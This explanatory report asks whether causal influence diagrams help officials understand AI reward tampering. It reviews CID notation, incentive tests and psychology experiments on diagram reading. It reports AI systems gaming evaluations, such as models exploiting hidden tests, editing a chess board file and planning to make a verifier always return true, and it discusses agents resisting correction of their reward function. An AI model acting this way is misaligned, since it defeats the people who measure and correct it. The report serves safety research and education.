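# Do causal and influence diagrams help non-experts understand AI alignment risks?

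## The diagrams, the risk and the readers

Causal diagrams and influence diagrams show how things affect one another, using boxes or circles (nodes) for the things and arrows for the effects. An influence diagram also shows the choices someone can make and the goals behind them. Decision analysts have used such diagrams since the early 1980s. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have used them to show how a system could gain by interfering with its own scoring. Some of these researchers also hope the diagrams will teach people outside the field.

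Those people include legislators, officials and newcomers to alignment, and most of them have no training in machine learning or causal modelling. It is an open question whether the diagrams help them, and nobody appears to have run an experiment to test what policymakers understand from an alignment diagram. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as risk communication and engineering, where the readers and the subject are different, and often the diagrams are too.

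### Reward functions and tampering

A reward function is the rule that turns what happens into the score an AI system learns to raise. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a toy world. An agent moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds, and at each moment it receives

reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

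The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, and in theory the rule matches that aim. In a real system, the rule is a program running on a computer. It depends on data about where the rocks and diamonds are, and its users may update it. An agent with enough access could tamper with the program, the data or the updates.

Reward tampering means raising the score by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the intended task. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with the information that goes into it. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out that it can write its own update. This update would replace the reward function with one that always gives the maximum, so the agent would no longer need to do its task.

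Tampering is narrower than reward hacking, a term that covers any unintended way of scoring well. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early example in which a boat in a racing game sped in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. The designers had chosen a poor scoring rule, so the boat could score well without altering the scoring program. This difference matters for diagrams because arrows can show the route from the agent to the scoring process that tampering requires, but not a poor rule, which sits inside a node.

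The evidence has changed since 2021, when Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

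The cheating made the measurement nearly useless. METR estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model's success rate falls to half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

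This case is close to reward tampering but does not meet the strict definition. The model took answers from the scoring process but, as far as METR's account shows, did not rewrite it. It also cheated on an outside test rather than on the reward that trained it. Some other cases come closer. Rogero reprints working notes that OpenAI models produced during training, which OpenAI researchers published in 2025. One reads, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." If the score depends on that check, the plan is small-scale tampering. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board, and it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. Editing that file resembles supplying false input more than rewriting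 a rule.

Researchers who measure such behaviour often count the two kinds together. For instance, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on tasks where the possible shortcuts include skipping a verification step, guessing answers from nearby data and tampering with the evaluation functions. A policymaker who reads that a model "reward hacks" therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether anyone saw it tamper with the scoring.

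### How to read three nodes

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a lawn as a simple example of a causal diagram in a tutorial on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish. The diagram has three nodes, for rain, a sprinkler and green grass. An arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler because the sprinkler comes on whenever it is not raining. Arrows also run from both rain and the sprinkler to the grass, because either will turn it green.

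An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B while everything else in the diagram is held fixed. To check the arrow from sprinkler to grass, somebody could turn on the sprinkler during a dry spell and watch the grass. Painting the grass green would not start the sprinkler, so there is no arrow from the grass to the sprinkler.

This is a stronger claim than "the two go together". Someone who looks out of the window and sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is not raining. Someone who walks out and turns the sprinkler on does not stop the rain. In symbols, with R for rain, S for sprinkler and G for grass, the drawing breaks the probability of any combination into three parts:

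P(R, S, G) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(G | R, S).

The middle part is the chance of the sprinkler being on, given the weather. Turning it on by hand replaces that part with a certainty and leaves the other two unchanged. Hammond and colleagues point out that the combined probabilities alone do not determine which part to replace. The arrows in a causal diagram supply that information, which a table of correlations lacks.

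If the owner puts the sprinkler on a timer, somebody might redraw the diagram without the arrow from rain to sprinkler. Leaving out the arrow is also a claim, that the weather doesn't affect whether the sprinkler runs. If the timer has a rain sensor, the new diagram is wrong, even though the remaining arrows are right.

A missing arrow in these diagrams is a stronger claim than an arrow. Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain that where no chain of arrows leads from one node to another, the second cannot depend on the first, whereas a chain of arrows means only that it can. Someone new to the diagrams may well assume the opposite, taking each arrow as a finding and each gap as a matter on which the diagram's creator had no view.

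An arrow also doesn't show how large an effect is. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which counted tampering with the scorer as one form of reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking in 0.8% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. An arrow from "agent" to "scorer" would be equally correct for both models. An official deciding which of the two to worry about would need these rates, which a diagram with only arrows doesn't show.

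The choice of nodes can also cause trouble, as a commenter on the lawn tutorial pointed out. In the commenter's example, a sensor starts the sprinkler only when it detects a violet cube on the grass. The owner puts out a cube that looks violet and goes away for a week, but the lawn dies because the cube's paint is a fine mix of red and blue, which the sensor doesn't register as violet. Someone replied that the owner and the sensor were measuring two different things under one name. That seems right, but people reading the diagram still have to work out which of the two the label means. This is probably harder in alignment diagrams, which have nodes for things like human preferences that are much less concrete than a violet cube.

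### Adding decisions and goals

An influence diagram uses different shapes for different kinds of node. In the lawn example, the sprinkler now belongs to a Mr Jones, who decides whether to run it, so it becomes a decision node, drawn as a rectangle. He wants green grass, so the grass becomes a utility node, drawn as a diamond. He can't control the rain, which stays round as a chance node. In this diagram, Mr Jones does best to run the sprinkler when it is dry. When it rains, his decision makes no difference to the grass.

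The arrow from rain to sprinkler is still there, but it now means that Mr Jones sees the weather before he decides. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the decision maker can observe before deciding. Alignment papers usually draw information links as dotted or dashed lines and causal arrows as solid ones. A missing information link also has a meaning, which is that the decision maker can't observe that variable before deciding. In a longer version of the story, Mr Jones sometimes sows grass seed, which birds like to eat. The birds can see the sprinkler but not the seed, and the diagram shows this only by having no arrow from the seed to the birds' decision.

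If the other arrows have the causal meaning described above, the diagram is a causal influence diagram, or CID. A researcher drawing an AI system this way puts the system's action in the rectangle and its reward in the diamond. If the reward function has its own node, an arrow from the action to that node shows that the system might be able to tamper with the function. Formal rules then determine what may follow from that arrow.

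Two features of this notation seem likely to confuse newcomers. Only the style of a line distinguishes "affects" from "can see", and the diamond seems to attribute a wish to a machine. The diamond doesn't show a qualification that Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) make in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. They describe the agent's utility as "a kind of fiction": a finished system may receive no reward once people are using it, but treating it as though it still pursued its training reward can be a good way to predict what it does.

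### Where the drawings came from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson, two decision analysts, introduced influence diagrams in the early 1980s. According to *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (2012), a chapter first printed in 2001 in a book on risk communication, analysts developed the diagrams as a convenient summary of an uncertain decision that would allow both formal analysis and "effective communication between experts and decision makers". The chapter uses them somewhat differently, as a first step in which experts set down what they know before anyone interviews the public or writes a leaflet.

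In 2003 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several decision makers, so the diagrams could represent games. Alignment researchers began using them around 2019. In their paper, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, then all at DeepMind, used this notation to redraw the best-known proposals for building safe, highly general AI. These included reward modelling, in which a system learns from human feedback what counts as success, and debate, in which two systems argue and a person picks the winner. Researchers could then compare two proposals in the same notation and see where their assumptions differed.

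The abstract of that paper ends with the hope that readers can use the drawings as "an accessible and visual introduction" to the leading proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI that can outperform people across a wide range of mental work. The paper does not test this hope on readers. It praises the notation's "high information density", which helps specialists but may make the diagrams harder for everyone else. Its first diagram, presented as the familiar case on which the others build, has nodes for states, actions and rewards at three successive moments. The lawn tutorial, which also aims to be accessible, assumes that its readers know some conditional probability. So "accessible" in this literature seems to mean accessible to a technically trained newcomer. Success with such newcomers would not establish much about whether the diagrams help legislators.

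This report also mentions several other kinds of diagram that researchers have tested or governments have used. Their lines mean different things. A flowchart shows the order of steps, so its arrows mean "and then". A fault tree starts from one failure and branches into the faults that could cause it, alone or in combination. A system map is a large causal diagram of a social or policy problem. It often includes feedback loops, which CIDs exclude (they show each moment in time separately instead). A Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) diagram lays out a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its lines show which evidence supports which claim.

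### What "help" could mean

Suppose an official looks at a small CID with two paths from an AI system's action to its score, one through the work the system does and the other through the reward function. "Did the diagram help?" can mean at least four things, and they need different tests.

The official might understand the diagram well enough to explain afterwards, in ordinary words, that the system could raise its score either by doing its task or by changing the scoring rule. Correct inference also requires answering questions that the diagram doesn't answer directly, such as what changes if engineers move the reward function to a computer the system cannot reach. The system could then no longer alter the function, but it might still falsify the data the function receives, and the rule might have been a poor one from the start. An official could therefore understand the diagram and still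 wrongly conclude that the move had made the system safe.

Whether diagrams lead to better choices is also a separate question. The official may have to choose between requiring that kind of isolation and paying for outside audits, which depends on costs and probabilities as well as on the arrows in a diagram. Testing people's choices also requires a standard for which option is better. A laboratory task can supply one, but real policy decisions seldom come with one, at least at the time.

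Finally, people have justified confidence when they are about as sure as they are entitled to be. A diagram could make an official surer of their answers without changing them, and no test of understanding could detect that harm. A diagram could also help by making someone less sure, for instance by showing a route they had not thought of.

All four need to be compared with prose, because officials without a diagram can still read the explanations of this risk that government bodies have written. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that the functions used to score an AI system must "resist gaming or subversion by the AI models". AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or put more effort into hiding it. A diagram is worth an official's time only if it improves on sentences like these or adds something to them.

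The relevant studies measure different kinds of help. Experiments with learners mostly test understanding and inference, other studies examine what people choose, and research on incomplete diagrams is more about confidence. A good result on one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

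## Reward tampering drawn as a causal influence diagram

A diagram with one path through the task and another through the reward function needs only four nodes, so a reader can work out by hand which conclusions follow from the diagram and which depend on numbers it omits.

### Four nodes and two paths

A rectangle, A, stands for the AI system's action. Two circles, S and F, stand for the state of the task and the reward function, both of which the action can change. A diamond, R, stands for the reward. Arrows run from A to both S and F, and from both S and F to R. The reward is the value the function returns for the task's state, or R = F(S).

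Two routes lead from the rectangle to the diamond:

- A → S → R: the system changes the state of the task, and the reward changes with it.
- A → F → R: the system changes the reward function, and the reward changes with it.

The designers want the system to take the first route. Everitt and colleagues explain in the reward-tampering paper that users benefit from the state of the world and rarely from the reward function. A user who wants diamonds in the goal area gains nothing from a program that only reports that they are there.

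The original version of this diagram covers three moments in time, with a node for the reward function at each, and has an extra node for the intended function, the one the designers were trying to write. Arrows from that node carry the user's corrections into the working function. Leaving these parts out makes the diagram easier to read, but the arrow from A to F then has to cover every way the system's behaviour can affect its reward function, including harmless ones. In the paper's gridworld, an agent that walks onto the user's square lets the user correct its reward function, as the designers hope, while an agent that walks around the user to avoid the correction is tampering. The difference depends on conditions the designers assumed would hold, which neither version of the diagram shows.

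### A test for incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave a formal meaning to the idea that an agent has a reason to influence something. Their "instrumental control incentive" rests on a what-if comparison. Take an agent that already follows a best possible policy, where a policy is a rule linking what the agent observes to what it does. Leave the outcome as it is, except for one variable X, and give X the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision, d. If the expected utility changes, the agent's influence over X makes a difference to its utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this is true of every best policy:

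E[U, with X as d would have made it | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here U is the utility, o is what the agent observes before deciding, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

Checking this condition requires numbers, but the paper also proves a test that uses only the diagram. A diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path along the arrows leads from the decision to the utility through X. "Admits" means that at least one set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, though others may not. In the reward-tampering diagram, F is on such a path, so the diagram admits an incentive on the reward function.

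A system can have an incentive to influence a variable only if its actions affect the variable and the variable affects its reward. The paper's example is a system that picks posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts can shift the user's opinions, and the shifted opinions affect the clicks, so the diagram allows for an incentive to shift them. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts because the system can't change what the user thought beforehand, so the test rules out an incentive to influence them. In the paper's redesign, the reward comes from the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. Shifting the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the incentive to do so disappears, provided that the model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions.

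So the test, like the arrows, can only rule things out. If there is no path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, but a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

### The same arrows with different numbers

Suppose the original reward function returns 5 when the task is complete and 0 when it isn't. The system can complete the task, or it can leave the task undone and tamper with the reward function, replacing it with one that always returns 10. A system that maximises reward will tamper, because tampering earns 10 and completing the task earns only 5.

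Now suppose the altered function returns 3. The diagram's nodes and arrows stay the same, because the system can still change the function and the function still affects the reward. But tampering now yields less reward than the intended work, so the same reward-maximising system does its job.

| Altered function returns | Honest work earns | Tampering earns | A reward maximiser | Instrumental control incentive on F? |
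|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | tampers | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | may do either | no |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | works honestly | yes |

The last column shows whether an incentive is present under the formal definition. When the altered function returns 10, the best policy is to tamper. Restoring the original function while leaving the task undone would cut the reward from 10 to 0, so the incentive is present. When the altered function returns 3, the best policy is honest work. It may be surprising that the incentive is present here too, but swapping in the altered function would cut the reward from 5 to 3, so the incentive is to leave the function alone. The incentive is absent only in the middle row, where honest work is one of two best policies and earns the same reward under either function.

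An official who heard that a system "has an instrumental control incentive on its reward function" would probably conclude that it will tamper with that function. The example shows that a system with this incentive may not tamper, and the diagram alone doesn't establish that the system has the incentive.

Arguments that an AI system would tamper therefore need a premise about the size of the rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent will rewire its own reward whenever it can, assuming that the reward after rewiring exceeds every genuine reward. This assumption is plausible if the agent can write any number into the reward function, but no arrow in the diagram represents it. Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper, but they note that it has nothing to gain if the function already gives the maximum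 reward in every state.

Whether tampering is the better choice also depends on its chance of success. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, earning 10 from the altered function when it works and nothing when it fails, it earns 10p on average. That is more than the 5 from honest work only when p is above one half. Better security lowers p, perhaps by enough to make honest work the better choice, but the arrow from A to F stays in the diagram until p reaches zero. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as systems become more capable, so in this example p would rise over time.

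### Judging the future by the present function

They prefer to remove the path rather than guard it. One method, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is current-reward-function optimisation. The system predicts each plan's outcomes and scores them with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

In the example, the original function gives 5 to a finished task and 0 to an unfinished one. Tampering leaves the task unfinished, so it now scores 0. The altered function might return 10 or 10 million, but its output no longer counts. In the diagram, a new node for the present function replaces F as the source of the arrow into R. The arrow from A to F remains because the system can still change the function. No path leads through F to the reward, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on F.

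This is the strongest kind of conclusion the notation supports, but a newcomer could easily miss its limits. The definition covers only influence that serves as a means to reward, so a system could still damage its reward function as a side effect of something else.

The conclusion can also change when the system acts more than once. If its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, the diagram gains a path from the first action to the later function, then to the later action, and then to outcomes that the first function scores. The system may now have a reason to protect its present function, including from people trying to correct it. In one version of the gridworld, the agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks. A standard agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, and collects both. Two other agents use their current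 function and lack the original reason to tamper. One plans for later changes, so it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. The other ignores the effect of later changes, lets the user correct it, and gathers diamonds, as the designers wanted.

Even that result holds only if certain arrows are absent from the diagram. For example, the reward function must not directly affect the outside world. Everitt and colleagues mention a case in which it could, where a system might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. They say that such assumptions would be easy to overlook without careful causal modelling, which is a good argument for the diagrams as a tool for specialists.

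For years this method was mostly theoretical. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a working training procedure. Each time an experience brings a reward that the system's reward model didn't predict, the procedure forecasts two futures, one in which the system learns from the experience and one in which it doesn't. It scores both with the system's current estimate of value and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. One test used rocks and diamonds again, with a switch that changed the reward for each rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The new procedure did about as well on the real task as a system trained on the true reward.

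The procedure needs some initial experience that is free of hacking, which for the gridworlds came from copies of the environment without the exploit. If the value estimate is never off by more than ε, the procedure is guaranteed to reject any experience that would worsen true performance by more than 2ε. The diagram doesn't show this margin of error, because an arrow in it is either present or absent.

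*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same graphical test to support a different training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. This removes the paths from the present action to future rewards. In one gridworld, agents with ordinary training learned to block a camera to score twice, while agents trained with MONA didn't. But the paper warns that a system might pursue such plans even without the incentive, for reasons that its training didn't directly encourage. The system also still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action.

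### Four misreadings and some captions

Several features of the notation could mislead a non-expert even when the diagram is correct. A caption might prevent each mistake, but nobody appears to have tested captions like the ones below.

**Readers could mistake an information link for an ordinary cause.** Fuller versions of the diagram have dotted arrows into the action, for instance from the current reward function. A newcomer could read such an arrow as "the function makes the system act this way", but it means only that the system can take the function into account. *Agent Incentives* describes an imaginary university that uses software to predict applicants' grades. The software can see each applicant's gender but has no incentive to use it, because gender has no bearing on grades in the example. A system may also be able to guess something that has no dotted arrow into its action. *The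 Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather-reporting system that receives measurements such as temperature and rainfall but no reading of sunshine. Since sunshine affects those measurements, the system may still be able to guess it. A suitable caption would be "Dotted arrows show what the system can see when it chooses, not what it will do with the information."

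The diamond usually represents a training score. It doesn't imply that the system feels a desire for a high score, or even that it learned to pursue one. Friedl and colleagues consider developers who train a system to report its beliefs honestly by giving it feedback on its behaviour. They prove that no training strategy of this kind is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. Training may instead produce a system that gives whatever answers people would judge to be true. The diagram of the training set-up, including the diamond, is the same whichever system results.

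Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes another way to assign a goal to the wrong thing. His designs use one diagram for the world where a system acts and another for the imaginary world where it plans. In one design, the safety controls exist only in the first world, so the planner has no direct incentive to remove them. Someone who assigns the planner's reward function to the whole system would wrongly conclude that a capable enough version must want the controls gone. For the simpler diagrams, a caption could read: "The diamond is the score that training is meant to raise. It is not a feeling, and the finished system may pursue something else."

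The table above shows why it is wrong to read a path in the diagram as a prediction, but specialists' shorthand encourages that reading. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) summarises the method by saying that a causal graph "tells us what the agent is incentivized to do". The main theorem in *MONA* states that an ordinary agent "has" a control incentive over all later rewards, although the path alone shows only that it may have one. These slips are minor among people who know the definitions, but a legislator's assistant who copied either phrase into a memo would present a possibility as a prediction.

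Prediction is hard even with much more information than a diagram contains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that a well-defined causal model of the world guides an AI system's behaviour, and shows that an observer could then infer bounds on the system's future decisions. A caption for the tampering path could say, "This route is open to the system. Whether the system takes it depends on rewards and abilities not shown here."

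**Readers may take a missing arrow to mean "unimportant".** In the grade predictor example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the software uses the high school to predict the grade. The best possible predictor therefore responds to race. But the diagram has no arrow from race to the predicted grade, so someone checking for discrimination might conclude that race plays no part. The paper suggests removing the high school from the predictor's inputs. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) makes a similar point about influence diagrams in general: a variable that contributes nothing directly to what someone values may still matter through its effects on other things.

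A missing arrow can also be the assumption a safety claim rests on, as with the one from the reward function to the outside world. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of how researchers draw out people's causal beliefs, says it is unclear whether study participants who draw these diagrams appreciate that a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow. Someone who only looks at a finished diagram has less reason to think about missing arrows than someone who draws it. The caption here could be: "No arrow means we assume no direct effect. If that is wrong, our conclusion may be wrong too."

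### A version for a briefing

Four captions are a lot of text for a diagram with four nodes. A briefing could use plain boxes, solid arrows and ordinary words instead:

- what the AI system does → the state of the task → its score
- what the AI system does → the scoring rule → its score

The two lines share their first and last boxes, so the drawing still has four boxes and four arrows. A caption underneath could read: "Doing the task or changing the rule could raise the system's score. This drawing does not show which would raise it more, or whether the system can change the rule."

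This version has no dotted arrows or diamond, so it avoids two of the four misreadings but loses the information those features conveyed. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a tutorial, notes that a plain causal graph doesn't distinguish chance, decision and utility nodes. The graphical test depends on that distinction because it involves finding a path from a decision to a utility. The labels restore some of this information through their wording, but an analyst would need the full diagram to check anything.

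The briefing version doesn't separate moments in time, so it can't show how a system might protect a faulty rule from correction. It also omits the path through false data, which stays open even if engineers prevent the system from changing the rule. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. A fifth box for "the data the rule receives" would restore this path, but it would also add two arrows and a third path to explain.

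A smaller diagram may not improve people's decisions either. *Treating symptoms or root causes* (2026) reports that earlier studies often did not find the expected benefits when people used causal diagrams to make decisions.

Holtman faced the same trade-off as a technical writer. He argues that natural language can't accurately express some of the self-reference inside a learning system, and he uses paired diagrams because a single one hides details. He also wants policy discussions to be open to everyone with a stake in them, but he concedes that his notation is too mathematical for some of those people and assumes that each group will have access to some technical expertise. On that view, an official's adviser would read the diagram and explain it to the official.

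### The dispute over what is inside the boxes

Some alignment researchers doubt that the diagrams are much use even to specialists. When the 2019 paper that redrew the main safety proposals appeared, Charlie Steiner objected in an online discussion that each box stands for a complicated function, and that the contents of the boxes usually hold far more information about an AI system than the connections between them. He also thought the choice of boxes could make comparisons unfair, and cited two proposals whose diagrams divide up the algorithms in very different ways. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. In iterated distillation and amplification, weaker systems help a person answer hard questions, and a stronger system learns from the results. Steiner suggested that if readers have to consult the text carefully to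 understand a diagram, perhaps the explanation should be left to the text. He accepted that a diagram can help to emphasize a particular point if somebody designs it for that purpose.

Tom Everitt replied that the diagrams did involve choices, and that most had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes to bring out the key dynamics of each proposal. He said the two proposals looked different because one is a broad idea and the other specifies its training in some detail. He had also looked at diagrams of information flow and had been surprised by how hard they were to make precise. CIDs have formal semantics, meaning that exact rules determine what each node and arrow implies.

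Steiner and Everitt both seem right, but about different readers. The numerical example supports Steiner, since everything that separates the system that tampers from the one that works honestly is inside the boxes. The work on current-reward-function optimisation supports Everitt, because the formal rules exposed assumptions that a looser drawing would have hidden. But only people who know those rules get that benefit. To anyone else, a CID looks much like any other chart with boxes and arrows, and for them Steiner's objection is stronger.

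Everitt and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in the 2019 paper, noting that a modeller can choose to merge or split nodes. In the four-node diagram, S and F could become a single node for "the state of the world", which includes the computer that stores the reward function. The drawing would then have one path, from the action through the world to the reward. It would be correct, but it wouldn't show a separate route for tampering, even though the system could still tamper. If a policymaker compares two companies' diagrams and finds a tampering path in only one, the reason may be that the other company merged the nodes, not that its system is unable to tamper.

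The same paper treats an agent's utility as a fiction that helps with prediction, a view philosophers call the intentional stance. It describes this view as less useful for some safety problems, such as inputs that trick an imperfect system, or a system that breaks down and stops behaving like an agent. A set of CIDs could therefore give newcomers a lopsided picture of AI risk in which every danger comes from a competent system pursuing its score.

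Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the method to agents that have limited memory and attention and repeatedly face the same kind of decision. They hope their models will help simulate how public policy affects the digital economy. Their diagrams add a pentagon to the usual shapes to represent how heavily an agent discounts the future. Extensions like this may make the models more realistic, but they also give newcomers more to learn.

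Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, assesses the approach in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). He counts it a success that the concepts brought order to safety problems that researchers had treated separately. He is less satisfied with their practical use, since only a handful of later projects had tested them in experiments. One reason is that an analyst must already know a good deal about causes and effects to draw the graph. Most leading AI systems don't contain an explicit causal model that an analyst could copy, and whatever they have learned about causes may be spread across millions of internal numbers. A redesign that removes a bad incentive may also make the system perform worse.

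His second criticism is that the graphical tests detect whether an incentive can be present but not how strong it is, although the behaviour people worry about often depends on the strength. Strength is difficult to measure because the definition involves combinations of events that can't occur together. Finding the incentive in the first row of the table above meant imagining one such combination, with the original reward function in place, as if the system had worked honestly, and the task undone, as if it had tampered. The reward for that combination is easy to fill in for a made-up example, but neither action would ever produce the combination in a real system, so there may be no data from which to estimate its reward.

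Carey recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they are relevant, rather than develop the concepts first and then look for uses. This also seems like sound advice for anyone preparing a briefing. A diagram that includes the route through false data is useful to an official deciding whether to require isolation of the reward function, but not to one deciding which company's system is more likely to tamper.

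## Experiments on learning and reasoning with diagrams

To decide whether isolating a reward function would be enough, an official has to find every route from the system's action to its score. Psychologists have tested people on much the same task. Their diagrams were about health or social policy, or were labelled only with letters, and none were about AI. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers.

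### What a diagram saves and what it costs

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared texts and diagrams that contain the same information. Text presents information in sequence, while a diagram organises it by position on the page. The four-node diagram of reward tampering, for example, can be written as four sentences: the action affects the task, the action affects the reward function, the task affects the reward, and the reward function affects the reward. To find the two routes from the action to the reward, a reader has to take one sentence, remember how it ends, look for another that begins there, and then go back for the other branch. In the diagram, all the arrows that leave a node start at the same place, so the reader finds each step next to the previous one. The diagram also makes it obvious that the two routes meet at the reward,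 which the sentences only imply.

The "sometimes" in the title is important because only readers who know the notation save this effort. Learning a notation also takes effort. *Identifying causal pathways with and without diagrams* (Corter, Mason and colleagues, 2011) cites the psychologist Shaaron Ainsworth, among others, for the point that people can find it hard to learn to construct and use a suitable diagram. Cheng, Lowe and Scaife write in *Diagrammatic Representations in Cognitive Science* that adults as well as children often struggle to get beyond a superficial understanding of textbook diagrams made of arrows, lines and boxes. When there are only four sentences to search, learning the notation could easily take more effort than the diagram saves.

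### A test with policy disputes

The experiment closest to a policymaker's task dates from 2007. Matthew Easterday, Vincent Aleven and Richard Scheines, of Carnegie Mellon University, gave 63 students short invented texts in which several parties disagreed about a policy. *The logic of Babel*, a follow-up study, reprints a text of this kind about childhood obesity. Everyone in it agrees that exercise reduces obesity, that junk food increases it, and that children who watch more television see more junk food commercials. A parents' group claims that the commercials make children eat more junk food. A lobbyist for the food industry replies that they affect only which brand children choose. Government scientists report that watching television makes people exercise less.

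A typical question is whether, according to the lobbyist and the scientists together, making children watch less television would reduce obesity. The correct answer is yes, because the lobbyist rejects the route through commercials but the scientists claim there is another through exercise. Students could answer "yes", "no" or "inconclusive", so guessing would score 33% on average.

One group had only the text. Another also had a correct diagram of the claims, in which each arrow was marked with a plus, a minus or a cross for "no effect". Disputed arrows were also labelled with the name of whoever made the claim. (CIDs have no such labels, although they would suit a policy area where experts disagree.) A third group had the text and a computer tool for drawing their own diagrams. After a pretest and about 15 minutes of training, all three groups answered questions on a new text with their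 aids, and then on another text without them.

| Group | Score with aids | Score without aids |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41% | 56% |
| Text and a correct diagram | 49% | 62% |
| Text and a drawing tool | 40% | 67% |

While the aids were available, the students with a correct diagram did significantly better than the other groups, but they still got about half the questions wrong. The tool made no difference at this stage, probably because none of the students who used it drew a correct diagram. Yet the tool group did best on the final test, when everyone had only text. Their practice at turning sentences into arrows seems to have improved how they read.

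Every group scored higher in the right-hand column, including the one that never saw a diagram. All the students worked through the texts in the same order, so the last text may have been easier, or they may have improved with practice. It is therefore more useful to compare groups on the same test. On the final test, the 11-point gap between the drawing group and the text group is the best evidence of learning. The diagram group scored between them, five points from one and six from the other, but with groups of this size those gaps are too small to support much of a conclusion.

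In *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, Mason (2013) also criticizes the experiment for giving the text group less information than the others. A correct diagram adds information to the text because whoever drew it has already worked out who claims what, which is much of the difficulty. A briefing diagram does the same for an official with conflicting documents, so the eight-point gain is relevant to briefings. But the analyst could have written a clear summary instead, and the experiment had no group with a summary. The participants were also students at one selective university, who had more training than most officials would get before a briefing.

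### When a diagram contradicts what readers believe

To find out where the mistakes came from, Easterday and colleagues asked four students and three experts to think aloud as they worked. The experts all had doctorates in philosophy and had done research on causal reasoning. One of them, working from text alone, said "My brain is fried" and gave up after getting none of the first half of the questions right.

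The people with a correct diagram mostly knew how to read it. Many of their errors arose when the diagram conflicted with something they already believed. The obesity diagram has an arrow from television to exercise but not from exercise to television. One student was asked whether making children exercise more would reduce the number of commercials they saw. She thought it would, since children who are exercising aren't watching television, so she read the arrow backwards and answered yes. She read arrows this way only when it led to a conclusion she already held. Easterday and colleagues call this "diagram confirmation bias".

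The same student had trouble with missing arrows. The training had taught her that if no arrows connect two things, the answer is no. She twice chose "inconclusive" instead, and said of one of these answers that she had wanted to say yes and had "kind of compromised". One of the experts also treated a missing arrow as an open question. That would be a misreading of a CID, but the expert's answer seems defensible here because this diagram recorded what various groups had said, and a group can leave out an effect without denying it.

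On one question, the expert also said he was supposed to answer no, but gave a different answer because he thought the diagram had left out an effect. The researchers regard this as arguably reasonable, since he kept the diagram's implications separate from his own opinion. A legislator who doubts that an AI system could change its own scoring rule might likewise say openly that the arrow showing this is wrong. It would be worse if the legislator accepted the diagram but interpreted the arrow in a way that removed the doubt, because the person giving the briefing might never notice.

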